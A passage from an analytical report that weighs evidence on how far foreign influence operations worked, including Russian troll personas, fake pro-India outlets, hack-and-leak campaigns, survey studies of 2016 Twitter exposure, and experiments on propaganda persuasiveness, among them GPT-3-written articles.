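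A persona that supplies one tweet among several has little effect on the article. When *HuffPost* covered the winner of Miss USA in 2017, it embedded ten tweets about her views, and the third came from @TEN_GOP, the agency's fake Tennessee Republican account. Without it, the editor could easily have found another critical tweet. The agency had more influence over the 12% of articles (about 14) for which its account was the only source of news.

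Having an audience mattered a great deal for these personas, unlike for Donovan or Badani. Only 19 of the 100 accounts appeared in any article, and five of those supplied 78% of the references. The researchers also searched for a random 20 of the agency's less popular accounts and found no references to them.

Most of the coverage came too late to affect the 2016 election. Reporters wrote only 23% of the articles before or during it, and just four of those discussed a candidate. Conservative accounts got the most attention because conservative outlets quoted them with approval and liberal outlets quoted them to criticise them. *The Twitter Exploit* concludes that social media figures alone probably underestimate the agency's reach. This is fair, but the researchers had no readership figures, so they couldn't estimate by how much.

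### Fake outlets with one important customer

The largest recorded network of front outlets targeted Pakistan. Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues (2020), investigators at EU DisinfoLab, called it Indian Chronicles and traced it to the Srivastava Group, a holding company in Delhi. Since 2005 the group had set up more than 750 fake media outlets covering 119 countries and registered over 550 domain names. The BBC's *The dead professor and the vast pro-India disinformation campaign* reports no evidence of a link to India's government. According to The Wire, the government responded that it "does not practice disinformation campaigns".

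The group often revived organisations that had closed. The Canners International Permanent Committee had represented the canned-food industry. After its revival, it sent students to the United Nations in Geneva to talk about Pakistan. Another revived body listed Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, as a participant in a UN meeting in 2007, a year after his death.

In May 2020, the network launched EU Chronicle, a site with invented journalists that supposedly covered European affairs. Within six months, 11 members of the European Parliament had written or endorsed articles for it. Asian News International (ANI), India's largest wire service, then presented those articles as the work of an independent European outlet. Indian newspapers and broadcasters rely heavily on ANI, and more than 500 fake local news sites also reproduced its reports.

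EU DisinfoLab found at least 13 cases where ANI had republished one of the politicians' articles, according to the BBC. Two of the politicians, from Bulgaria and Poland, denied writing the pieces under their names. A third, Thierry Mariani of France, said the views were his own and that he supported India's government. He would presumably have expressed them elsewhere without EU Chronicle.

Machado and colleagues judged that ANI's reports were the only valuable coverage these articles received. So hundreds of fake outlets had little audience of their own and served mainly to give a real news agency European material to quote.

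The quality of the fakes hardly mattered. In *#BadSources*, Machado and Alaphilippe (2023) examined the International Forum for Rights and Security, a Canadian think tank that had legally ceased to exist in 2014. Its website listed more than 70 conference speakers, most of whom appear to be imaginary. Two real professors told the investigators they had never attended the conference where the site placed them. One speaker at a January 2020 conference described an event that did not happen until mid-February.

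ANI nevertheless quoted the think tank more than 200 times between May 2021 and January 2023, usually as the basis for the whole article. Hardly any other established news organisation quoted it. A few minutes' checking would have exposed the fake, but it succeeded because one distributor didn't check or didn't care. Better writing would have made little difference to ANI, though it might have persuaded other agencies to quote the think tank.

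Machado and Alaphilippe guess that the operators invented Europeans and North Americans because Indian readers would find them more credible than Indian sources. They estimate, without readership data, that the articles reached "hundreds of thousands, if not millions" of readers. ANI could have quoted plenty of real Indian critics of Pakistan, so the value of the invented ones depends on how much foreign names impressed readers, and nobody has tested that.

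Most of the effects the investigators list are things the operation organised itself, such as demonstrations, posters in Geneva, events inside the European Parliament and trips for MEPs. Pakistan also summoned the Swiss ambassador, a real diplomatic event that put the network in Category Six of the Breakout Scale. This shows that the campaign angered Pakistan's government, but not that it turned European or UN officials against Pakistan.

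### Stolen documents and the personas that released them

In a hack-and-leak operation, hackers steal real documents and publish them, often through a fabricated persona. Reporters may be interested in the documents no matter who supplies them, so the persona's contribution has to be judged separately.

In June 2016 the GRU opened DCLeaks, a website for emails it had stolen from American political figures, and presented it as the work of American activists. The officers used Alice Donovan's Facebook account to create a page for the site. Over four months the page's 22 posts drew 834 engagements, about 38 each, according to CyberScoop. The day after the Democratic National Committee announced that Russians had hacked it, the GRU introduced "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone Romanian hacker responsible for the hack.

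International attention came only after WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, released more than 20,000 Democratic Party emails and other files on 22 July, three days before the party's convention. A month earlier, WikiLeaks had asked Guccifer 2.0 for new material, promising "a much higher impact than what you are doing". The US Department of Justice later charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking and release of the documents.

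The personas did more than the 834 engagements reflect. The DCLeaks website received more than a million page views before it closed in March 2017, though many of those visitors probably came because of the news coverage. According to the *Mueller Report*, GRU officers also privately sent certain reporters links and passwords to pages of the site that weren't yet public, and they didn't need followers to offer reporters exclusive documents this way.

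Guccifer 2.0 helped the GRU by giving WikiLeaks and reporters somebody to deal with and by offering the public an explanation for the hack that didn't involve Russia. But WikiLeaks didn't reveal where it had got the files, so people who read the emails there had no contact with the persona. WikiLeaks had also accepted anonymous leaks for years, so the GRU could probably have delivered the documents without inventing anyone.

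The Stanford Internet Observatory calls the effect of hack-and-leak operations on the 2016 election "particularly remarkable". The press coverage supports that description if "effect" means the effect on what Americans were discussing, but it can't show how many of them voted differently as a result.

The GRU used the same method against the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which had recommended banning Russia's team from the 2016 Olympics. Through a persona called Fancy Bears' Hack Team, it released athletes' medical files to suggest that Americans and Europeans were cheating with official permission. WADA said the hackers had altered some of the files. The group's Facebook posts got relatively little engagement, but RT, *Wired* and *The Guardian* all covered the leak.

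A British case in 2019 shows even more clearly how little a persona could do alone. On 21 October a Reddit user called "Gregoratior" posted 451 pages of confidential papers about trade talks between Britain and the United States, and predicted that they would "make some noise". The post got five comments in a forum with nearly a million subscribers, according to the BBC's *General election 2019* (2019).

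Gregoratior then spent almost three weeks trying to get noticed. A new Twitter account sent nearly identical messages to the Labour Party, journalists, conspiracy theorists, the singer Bette Midler and the bookseller Waterstones. Somebody also posted the link at least five times on the message board 4chan and on a site that lets readers upload their own stories. Hardly anyone responded, and the accounts stopped posting on 11 November.

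On 19 November Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, held up a heavily censored version of the same papers in a televised election debate. The campaign group Global Justice Now had obtained it legally through a freedom of information request. After the debate, somebody emailed the group to say that the full version was on Reddit. On 27 November Corbyn presented the uncensored papers at a press conference, and the story stayed in the headlines for days.

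Nobody has established who sent that email, and Labour has never explained how it got the papers. If one of the operators sent it, their persistence eventually worked. If the sender was a stranger who had found the Reddit post, the operators' three weeks of messages achieved nothing, and posting the papers was enough. Either way, the censored pages shown on television had given people a reason to want the full ones.

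According to the BBC's *General election 2019* (2020), Reddit attributed the accounts to a Russian campaign but refused to show its evidence. Nimmo told the BBC that the methods were "absolutely identical" to those of Secondary Infektion, whose stories almost always went unnoticed. The main difference was that Secondary Infektion usually spread forgeries. The trade papers seem to have been authentic, and no British official called them fake.

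Of these cases, this one comes closest to comparing different documents with the persona held constant. Equally crude accounts with no following posted all of Secondary Infektion's items, and the one that a party leader held up was genuine. But it was also the one about a live election issue, the future of the National Health Service, on which Corbyn was already campaigning. Being genuine wasn't enough on its own, since the same pages had attracted only five comments in October.

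The papers' effect on the vote is unknown. Labour lost the election in December, but it might have lost by more without them. Corbyn had already used the censored version to accuse the government of planning to sell the health service, so any further effect of the leak would have come from what the missing text added to that argument.

### Missing readers and missing refusals

Publications can usually count visits to an article, but outside investigators rarely see the figures. CounterPunch came closest to giving one when its editors wrote that people had read Donovan's articles but had not spread them widely. Without readership figures, the network's reach is hard to estimate. The 90 articles that The Daily Beast found would have reached at most 45,000 people at 500 readers each, or up to 1.8 million at 20,000 each. Both readership figures are hypothetical, and nothing published about the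 case rules out either.

Even exact readership figures wouldn't show whether anyone changed their mind. In most of these cases researchers can no longer compare readers with non-readers, because editors deleted the articles once they learned the truth. The outlets' politics would also complicate the comparison, since readers of an anti-war site probably opposed American air strikes before they read Alice Donovan.

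Failed pitches are the other large gap in the evidence. Investigators find fake authors through their published work, so they miss personas that every editor rejected. About 13 of Donovan's articles reached CounterPunch's editors, who published five, a success rate of 38%. The magazine also rejected "dozens" of Mangal's articles. If that means at least 24, the GRU's combined success rate there was 14% or less. The pro-Emirati personas would have needed about 240 pitches to place 90 articles at a 38% success rate, and more than 600 at 14%.

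How much AI could add depends partly on which acceptance rate is right. If operators wrote 240 articles and editors accepted 90, the number of articles was the main limit, and using AI to write more would lead to many more placements. If editors were already refusing most submissions, more articles of the same quality would mainly lead to more refusals, unless better English persuaded editors, as it might have in Mangal's case.

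Successful personas may also be missing from the record. The Daily Beast connected its 19 personas through shared traits, including Twitter accounts created in the same two months, stolen photographs and work for the same two websites. An invented columnist with an original photograph, a single employer and no links to other fakes would have none of these traits and could still be writing undetected.

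## Surveys matched to what people saw on Twitter

Nobody knows which CounterPunch subscribers read Alice Donovan's articles or what they thought beforehand. On Twitter, researchers could look up which accounts a user followed and work out which posts had reached them. Two research teams combined this information with surveys that asked the same people the same political questions more than once. This let them test whether people who had contact with the Internet Research Agency's accounts changed their opinions more than people who did not.

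### How the matching worked

The larger study, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), covers the 2016 election. It used interviews by the polling firm YouGov with 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter accounts. YouGov questioned them in three waves from April to the end of October 2016, then contacted them again after the election to ask whether they had voted and for whom.

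The researchers recorded which accounts each person followed and retrieved everything those accounts had posted in the eight months before the election, about 1.2 billion posts. They then searched the posts for accounts that Twitter later linked to the agency and counted the Russian tweets that could have appeared in each respondent's feed.

Repeating the questions matters because people who received Russian tweets already differed from people who did not. In an invented example, a woman who received 50 of the tweets rated her support for a border wall at 60 out of 100 in April and 64 in October, while a man who received none went from 30 to 34. A single survey in October would have found a 30-point gap between them, which could be mistaken for an effect of the tweets. Comparing the changes avoids this mistake, since both people moved by four points.

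This method removes the influence of anything that stayed the same during the campaign, such as long-standing party loyalty, but not of things that changed. A man who was warming to Donald Trump over the summer might have started following Trump supporters who retweeted the agency, which would make the tweets look persuasive even if they weren't. The tweets could also look less persuasive than they were, because someone who strongly supported Trump in April could hardly move any closer to him.

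Eady and colleagues therefore say that they cannot confidently call their results causal. An experiment would have required sending Russian propaganda to randomly chosen voters during an election, which no ethics board would allow.

### Who received the tweets

About 63% of respondents had at least one of the agency's tweets in their feeds. Most did not follow a Russian account. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came from retweets by ordinary users whom the respondents followed.

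These figures measure potential exposure. The 1.2 billion posts average about 800,000 per person, or 3,500 a day, far more than anybody reads. Roughly 677,000 of them, or one in 1,800, came from Russian accounts.

In the last month of the campaign, when the agency was busiest, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. In each week of that month, at least half of respondents received no Russian posts.

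The average is misleading because a few people received most of the tweets. The top 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the top 10% for 98%. In a sample of 1,496, the top 1% is 15 people, who must have received about 32,000 Russian posts each over eight months, or 140 a day. The bottom 90% received about ten each in the same period.

Exposure to posts from news outlets and politicians was spread more evenly, with 1% of respondents accounting for 24% and 37% of exposures respectively. A figure that depends on 15 people could easily change in another sample, but the broader pattern is less likely to, because the next 135 people also received far more than the remaining respondents.

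The people who received the most Russian posts were mostly those a pro-Trump campaign had little need to persuade. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no sign that strong Democrats received unusually many, as they might have if the agency had been reaching Bernie Sanders's supporters to turn them against Hillary Clinton.

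A much larger set of tweets supports the same conclusion. In *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign*, Serafino, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed 171 million tweets about the election from 11 million users. They classified 28% of all the users as favouring Trump, compared with 73% of those who interacted with the agency's accounts.

Eady and colleagues used their sample to estimate how many Americans the agency could have reached on Twitter. In 2016 about 21% of the country's 245 million adults, or 51 million people, used Twitter, and 63% of them is about 32 million. That is more than 20 times the 1.4 million people Twitter counted as having engaged with the tweets. But if the sample was typical, about half a million of the 32 million received 70% of the exposures, and most of the others received a handful of tweets they may never have noticed.

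### Issues, polarisation and votes

Respondents placed themselves, Trump and Clinton on scales for eight issues, including the border wall, tariffs on China and Trump's proposed ban on Muslims entering the country, and on a scale from liberal to conservative. Eady and colleagues measured perceived polarisation as the distance between where respondents placed the two candidates.

The study recorded whether a person had received any Russian tweets, and also used the logarithm of the number received. The logarithm keeps a few heavy recipients from dominating the result. On this scale, a person who received 30,000 tweets counts for about four times as much as one who received ten, instead of 3,000 times as much.

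Neither measure predicted a shift toward Trump's positions or a wider perceived gap between the candidates. Two of the 36 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither suggested that the tweets had increased polarisation.

A result that is not significant may only mean that the sample was too small, so Eady and colleagues also calculated which effects their data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a hypothetical standard deviation of 25 points, that limit would be five points.

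That rules out a dramatic shift in the electorate's opinions, but it leaves plenty of room for small effects. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which television advertisements about immigration and gay and transgender rights changed opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. If the agency's tweets had worked as well as those advertisements, Eady and colleagues' study could not have detected the effect.

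The study measured changes in vote choice in three ways. It compared the candidate each person preferred in April with their actual vote, and with the preference they gave just before the election. A third, broader measure also counted moves to a third party or to not voting, because the agency had urged some Americans to do one or the other. All the estimates leaned slightly toward Clinton, and none was statistically significant.

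The researchers simulated how respondents would have voted without any Russian tweets. The estimated effect of the tweets on support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points in actual votes (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78) and −0.4 points on each of the other two measures.

### The vote estimate and Wisconsin

Eady and colleagues compare the vote estimate with Trump's lead of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they describe as his closest victory. His leads in Michigan (0.23 points) and Pennsylvania (0.72) were smaller. Wisconsin is still the right test, because Clinton needed all three states to win and Trump's lead was largest there.

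Two corrections are needed before the study's upper limits can be compared with Wisconsin's margin of 0.77 points to judge whether the tweets could have decided the election. The top of the interval, 0.78, is just above that margin, but Eady and colleagues also write that the effect was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations. These limits are inconsistent, because a 90% interval leaves 5% of simulations above its top, so 95% should fall below 0.78. The discrepancy matters little, since both limits need the corrections.

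The estimates cover only Twitter users, so they aren't directly comparable to the margin among all voters. If Twitter users made up 21% of voters, as they did of adults, and the tweets influenced nobody else, 0.78 points among Twitter users would be about 0.16 points among all voters.

The other correction makes the tweets look more important. The researchers measured how many people moved from Clinton to Trump. Each switch takes a vote from Clinton and gives it to Trump, so his lead grows by twice the share of people who switch.

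| Effect on Trump's vote, in percentage points | Among Twitter users | Among all voters | Change in Trump's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | −0.18 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Limit given in the text | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Top of the 90% interval | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Even the highest of these figures is less than half of Trump's lead in Wisconsin. The top of the interval would account for the whole lead only if Twitter users had made up about half of the state's voters.

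This calculation covers only Twitter. According to Eady and colleagues, Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users, which would be roughly 74% of adults. If the agency's Facebook posts had changed Facebook users' votes by 0.78 points, the top of the Twitter interval, Trump's lead would have grown by more than a point, enough to decide Wisconsin. The study provides no evidence that this happened, and its central estimate is a shift toward Clinton. But nobody has matched a survey to Facebook feeds from 2016, so the Twitter result cannot rule it out.

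The average may also hide effects on particular groups. The agency worked hard to discourage black Americans from voting. The sample roughly matched the voting-age public, about 12% of whom were black, so it probably included about 180 black respondents. An effect on them alone would have had to be large to show up in the overall figures.

### Partisans in late 2017

An earlier study was much less able to detect an effect, though it has often been cited as evidence that the agency changed nobody's mind. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) reused a survey that the researchers had designed for a different experiment. The survey covered 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. YouGov interviewed them in October and November 2017, and Twitter gave the researchers unpublished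 data that identified the agency's accounts.

The researchers looked for changes in six outcomes over the month. Four came from the survey:

- how warmly people felt toward the other party
- whether they would mind working with its members or having one marry into the family
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- how they answered ten questions about policy

The other two measures, taken from Twitter, were the number of political accounts a person followed and the share of those accounts on the person's own side. Contact with the agency's accounts had no significant effect on any of the six.

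Only 44 people first came into contact with an agency account between the two interviews. The researchers compared them with 1,106 people who had no recorded contact. The uncertainty in this comparison depends mainly on the smaller group. If changes in opinion have the same standard deviation in both groups, the standard error of the difference is √(1/44 + 1/1,106), or about 0.15 standard deviations.

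An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, which here means about 0.3. A study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.3 about half the time and a true effect of 0.2 about three-quarters of the time. It would detect an effect of 0.43 about 80% of the time. These figures are approximate because Bail and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model that adjusted for age, income and other traits, but adjustments can't make estimates based on 44 people as precise as estimates based on several hundred.

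Bail and colleagues knew about the problem and ran a longer test with more people. YouGov had asked nearly all of the respondents to place themselves on a five-point ideological scale at various times between February 2016 and April 2018. The researchers compared people who had come into contact with the agency's accounts once or more, twice or more, and three times or more with everyone else. Applying the same approximation to each comparison shows how much the longer test improved matters:

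| Comparison | People with contact | Others | Standard error | Effect it would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, six outcomes | 44 | 1,106 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Two years, one or more contacts | 213 | 1,017 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Two years, two or more | 110 | 1,120 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Two years, three or more | 67 | 1,163 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The longer test also found no significant effect, and its estimates leaned slightly toward less polarisation. It could have detected an effect half the size of the smallest one the one-month test could detect, but only on one outcome, and a five-point scale records only fairly big changes of view.

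The groups were also less distinct than they seem. Bail and colleagues counted someone as having contact if a friend mentioned an agency account in a tweet, even if the person never saw it. They could not count retweets of the agency's posts by people a respondent followed, because Twitter had deleted those along with the originals. Retweets were the main way the agency's posts reached people in 2016, so some of the 1,106 respondents counted as having no contact had probably received Russian tweets. Mixing the groups this way would shrink any real difference between them. Bail and colleagues tested how much the missing data mattered and concluded that it was unlikely to change their findings.

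The timing was also unfavourable, because Twitter had already suspended many of the accounts in early 2017, cutting the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. The study excluded independents, whom the agency might have found easier to persuade.

Its description of the audience is more informative than its null result. The best predictor of contact with the agency's accounts was the share of the political accounts a person followed that belonged to their own party, and the next best was interest in politics. Among people who had contact, the agency's accounts made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. Both studies, a year apart, found that the agency mostly reached politically committed people and that its posts were a tiny part of their Twitter use.

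### Polls and betting odds

Some researchers did find signs of an effect when they looked at totals over time instead of at individuals. In a 2019 study in *First Monday*, Damian Ruck and a team at the University of Tennessee compared weekly retweets of the agency's accounts in 2016 with the candidates' standing in opinion polls. They used vector autoregression, which tests whether past values of one series help predict a second series beyond what the second series' own past values predict.

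Ruck's team found that Trump's poll numbers tended to rise about a week after retweets of the Internet Research Agency's tweets did, according to the abstract of *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* on beSpacific. An extra 25,000 retweets a week, or about ten per tweet, predicted a gain of about one percent in his polls, The Washington Post reported. The relationship held when the team accounted for the popularity of Trump's own tweets.

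Ruck's team wrote that it had tested "prediction, not causality", though some headlines presented the result as evidence that Russian propaganda had helped Trump. According to Reason (2019), the researchers thought it unlikely that 25,000 retweets could move one percent of the electorate by themselves. About 137 million Americans voted, so each retweet would have had to win over about 55 people.

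Ruck's result is also hard to reconcile with the survey evidence. If the gain had come entirely from Twitter users, about 5% of them would have had to move to Trump to shift the whole electorate by 1%, but the top of Eady and colleagues' interval for the whole campaign is 0.78 points. Ruck's result could still reflect real persuasion if the agency's Twitter activity rose and fell with its work on Facebook, where most of the persuasion might have taken place.

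A simpler explanation is that Trump's supporters retweeted more when his campaign was going well. After a good debate for Trump, they could retweet @TEN_GOP that evening, while pollsters needed several days to interview people and publish the results. Retweets would then come before the rise in the polls without causing it. This would also explain why retweets of the agency's tweets didn't predict Clinton's poll numbers, which surprised Ruck because so much of the propaganda attacked her. Ruck said "we still don't know" whether the trolls changed the outcome.

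Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, used Russian public holidays to separate the agency's activity from American events. The agency's staff took those days off, and the number of tweets fell by 35%. Americans don't celebrate holidays such as Russia's Defender of the Fatherland Day, so a change in American politics on those days might be an effect of the missing tweets.

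Almond and colleagues studied betting markets, where prices reflect how likely traders think each party is to win. On Russian holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, the Democrats' implied chance of winning was about one percentage point higher, and the Republicans' about one point lower. American holidays had no such effect. The researchers extrapolated that removing the trolls altogether would have moved the odds by about three points.

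This is the best evidence that the agency affected American politics as a whole, but it comes from only 15 holidays. Russia has no public holidays between 12 June and 4 November, and the researchers dropped 4 November 2016 because they lacked betting data for the days after it. Their evidence therefore ends in June 2016, before either party's convention and well before the agency's busiest months.

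It is also unclear how the missing tweets could have moved prices so quickly. Even at the campaign's peak, cutting the agency's output by a third would have removed only about one post a day from the average feed. The trolls returned to work the next day, so one quiet day should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of who would win in November. If the effect was real, the tweets may have influenced traders' mood more than voters' intentions. Almond and colleagues found no effect of Russian holidays on the general mood of English-language tweets, on stock prices or on early betting for the 2020 election, though they had only eight holidays to test for 2020.

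Serafino and colleagues also studied timing but got a different result. They counted tweets every 15 minutes and tested whether activity by the agency's accounts predicted later activity by Trump's supporters, Clinton's supporters and undecided users. The agency's accounts had little influence, while strong supporters of both candidates had a great deal.

A group of about 30,600 other accounts that Twitter had suspended did predict what undecided users and weak supporters tweeted. That is nearly 60 times as many accounts as the agency had in the data. Nobody has shown who ran them, and Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, including ordinary abuse. The test also measured how much people tweeted, which may have little to do with how they voted.

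Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Twitter Users’ Behavior Before and After Contact*, followed users for a year after an agency account first contacted them. According to Almond and colleagues, the frequency and sentiment of the users' tweets changed significantly. The study can't show what caused these changes, and Dutta and colleagues say that they did not intend to establish causality. The agency may have contacted people who were already becoming more politically active, and an election year changed how many people tweeted.

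### Jamieson's argument

In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, made the best-known case that the Russians decided the 2016 election. She concluded that they probably did, though not certainly. She combined evidence about the election with decades of research on political communication, and her argument doesn't require the agency to have converted committed voters.

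In *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*, Jamieson (2019) argues that the Russians tilted the balance of messages against Clinton through the agency's posts and stolen emails. As the election approached, up to one in eight likely voters had not chosen a candidate. Such voters tend to judge candidates on whatever issues dominate the news, and Jamieson's research on the 2000 and 2008 elections had found that a candidate who faces more negative messages than the opponent is likely to lose support. Trump's combined lead in the three decisive states was only 78,000 votes.

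The last step favours Jamieson even more than it seems to, because moving 39,000 people from Trump to Clinton in the right places, about 0.3% of the votes cast in the three states, would have changed the result. No survey of 1,500 people could detect such a small change, so a null result doesn't refute the claim that a small effect was decisive.

The surveys do challenge the claim that the agency's tweets tilted the balance of messages. In the last month of the campaign, they made up about 3% of the posts that the average respondent received from the agency, news media and politicians combined, so even if all of them had attacked Clinton, the balance would hardly have changed. Late deciders would have received even fewer if they resembled the independents in the sample, who received a ninth as many as strong Republicans did.

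Jamieson's evidence about late deciders has a similar weakness. Ruck cites a CNN analysis that most of the 13% who decided in the final week, when the agency was posting heavily, chose Trump. But voters were also hearing other campaign news that week, including the FBI's decision to reopen its investigation of Clinton's emails.

The argument is stronger for Facebook, which neither survey team studied. Jamieson found that 40 of the agency's Facebook ads were each displayed more than 10,000 times in October 2016, and 28 of those were aimed at black Americans. In November, 27 of the 28 ads that passed that mark were. These figures show whom the agency wanted to reach, but not whether the ads kept anyone from voting.

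The case for Russian influence on the election is strongest for the stolen emails. Press coverage of Clinton became more negative after 7 October, when WikiLeaks began publishing her campaign chairman's messages, and before the FBI's announcement on 28 October. Respondents received 106 posts a day from news media, and some of those would have been about the emails. If the Russians did swing the election, they more likely did it through this coverage, which depended little on fabricated personas.

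### Distrust caused by news of the interference

Eady and colleagues suggest that the agency may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. People who believe that a foreign power fooled their neighbours may stop trusting elections, even if hardly any of those neighbours saw the propaganda.

Experiments support part of this. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Tomz and Weeks found that Americans who learned of foreign intervention in an election lost faith in their democracy. In a summary for IRiSS, Stanford's social science institute, they reported that confidence among Democrats fell by 22 to 45 points in some of the experiments.

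These effects are far larger than any found for the agency's own posts. But the 22 to 45 points are for cases in which a foreign country openly used endorsements or threats rather than fake accounts. Respondents also answered right after learning of the intervention, so the figures don't show how long the distrust would last.

In an experiment reported in *Russian meddling in U.S. elections* (2022), Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick showed 916 American social media users news reports that described the agency's influence as either certain or uncertain. The reports did not significantly change how much influence people thought the agency had on the general public. The degree of certainty did affect how much influence they thought it had on Republicans and on Democrats, and those beliefs affected their confidence in elections and satisfaction with democracy.

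The last link is the weakest because the researchers could randomly assign the news reports but not the beliefs. People who already distrusted elections may have been more likely to think that the agency had fooled other voters.

The same doubt applies to *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others reduces our own satisfaction* (Nisbet, Mortenson and Li, 2021). In March 2020 they surveyed 2,474 Americans and found that people were less satisfied with democracy the more they thought misinformation influenced other voters. That belief accounted for nearly 5% of the variation in satisfaction, and the pattern was the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Among Democrats and independents, people who followed political news closely were more likely to believe this. But Nisbet and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, and they say they can't make strong claims about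 whether the belief or the dissatisfaction came first.

None of this work measures how much of Americans' distrust after 2016 came from news about the agency. Democrats had just lost an election in which their candidate won more votes, which would have lowered many people's faith in the system even without Russian interference. News reports also covered the stolen emails and the agency's fake accounts together, so their effects would have been hard to separate even with a well-timed survey.

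If the agency did cause distrust, the quality of its personas had little to do with it. Journalists, members of Congress and the platforms told the public about the personas, most insistently after Twitter and Facebook had closed the accounts. An operation with almost no audience could have the same effect if enough people believed it had worked, which may be why the agency boasted of interfering in the 2018 midterms.

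## Experiments in which people read the propaganda

Matching surveys to Twitter feeds can show that a post was available to someone, but not that they read it. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose some people to read or watch real propaganda, then ask everyone the same questions and compare the groups' answers. The random choice makes the groups alike beforehand, so a clear difference in their answers is an effect of the material.

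### Six articles from covert campaigns

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. The team reduced each article to the one claim it seemed designed to spread, such as that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, or that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. Several of the six claims were false or debatable.

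The team surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Each person first rated four of the claims without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two subjects and rated those claims. The first ratings served as the control. Participants learned only after the survey that the articles came from propaganda sources.

Some participants read the original articles, and others read versions written by OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, then had it write three articles on each subject.

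| What participants had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All 18 GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from improved prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles on each subject, from improved prompts | 52.7% |

Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-3, so its scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The last row also makes GPT-3 look better than it should, because the researchers picked its best-performing articles after seeing how participants responded, while the human propagandists had only one attempt per subject.

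For the period before generative AI, the relevant result is that reading one short human-written article raised agreement by 23 percentage points. About 76% of people would not have agreed without reading an article, so the articles persuaded roughly three in ten of them.

The original propaganda articles persuaded readers despite mediocre writing. They contained typos and grammatical errors, only 52.4% of readers thought them well written, and 38.7% found them trustworthy. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on both measures but persuaded slightly fewer people, mainly because a few of them did badly. Better prose evidently added little once people were reading, but it could still help an article reach them. CounterPunch, for example, rejected dozens of awkward submissions from the GRU persona Sophie Mangal.

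The choice of claims probably explains much of the 23-point effect. Few Americans probably had a firm view on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall, so people who had just read that it had were likely to rely on what they read. That would also explain why the effect was fairly consistent across parties, ideologies and levels of news consumption. Agreeing with such a claim right after reading it is much easier than changing one's mind about a candidate.

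### Russian memes with and without their source

RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits Its Mark* (2020), by Todd Helmus and colleagues, tested material closer to what the Internet Research Agency had produced by showing Americans real memes from Russia's campaign around the 2016 election. Some participants learned that the memes were Russian, and some watched a short video on media literacy. The researchers recorded emotional reactions and asked whether people would "like" or share each meme, so the results concern engagement more than belief.

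Reactions to the memes split along party lines, according to the key findings reprinted on the blog barnoldlaw (2020). People who responded warmly to a meme were more likely to say they would like or share it. The strongest responses came from two groups the researchers called the "Partisan Left", who leaned left and read *The New York Times*, and the "Partisan Right", who leaned right and got their news from Fox News or far-right outlets. Both groups responded strongly to memes that matched their own politics.

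RAND concluded that the propaganda worked at least partly as intended, because it provoked partisan feeling. But the agency had copied many of its memes from Americans, who could provoke the same feeling without Russian help.

Telling people the source is the more useful test here because it changes only what they know about who sent the meme. When told, both partisan groups became less enthusiastic and less inclined to like memes from their own side. Across the whole sample, disclosure reduced likes only for memes with a pro-American theme, and no other effect on liking or sharing was statistically significant. So hiding the sponsor did help the Russians, but mostly with people who already agreed with the message.

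The media-literacy video reduced the Partisan Right's likes for pro-American and right-leaning memes. IREX, which supplied the video's material, says partisans on both sides became 8–17% less likely to like a Russian meme, but the passage it quotes from RAND mentions only the Partisan Right.

*Countering Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* (Posard, Reininger and Helmus, 2021), a follow-up study based on focus groups and interviews, found that most participants wrongly assumed Americans had made the memes. Posard said at a National Press Foundation event that partisans would happily attack the other side but "just do not want Russia or China to tell them to hate".

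Outside a laboratory, a warning can have this effect only if people notice it. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (2020) reports that labels identifying RT as Russian state media reduced the effect of its election misinformation only when the platform displayed them prominently. In a 2022 experiment from *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tags like Twitter's did not reduce belief in false claims by state media, apparently because people rarely noticed them. A fabricated persona has no such tag until someone exposes it.

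### Chinese state media and friendly influencers

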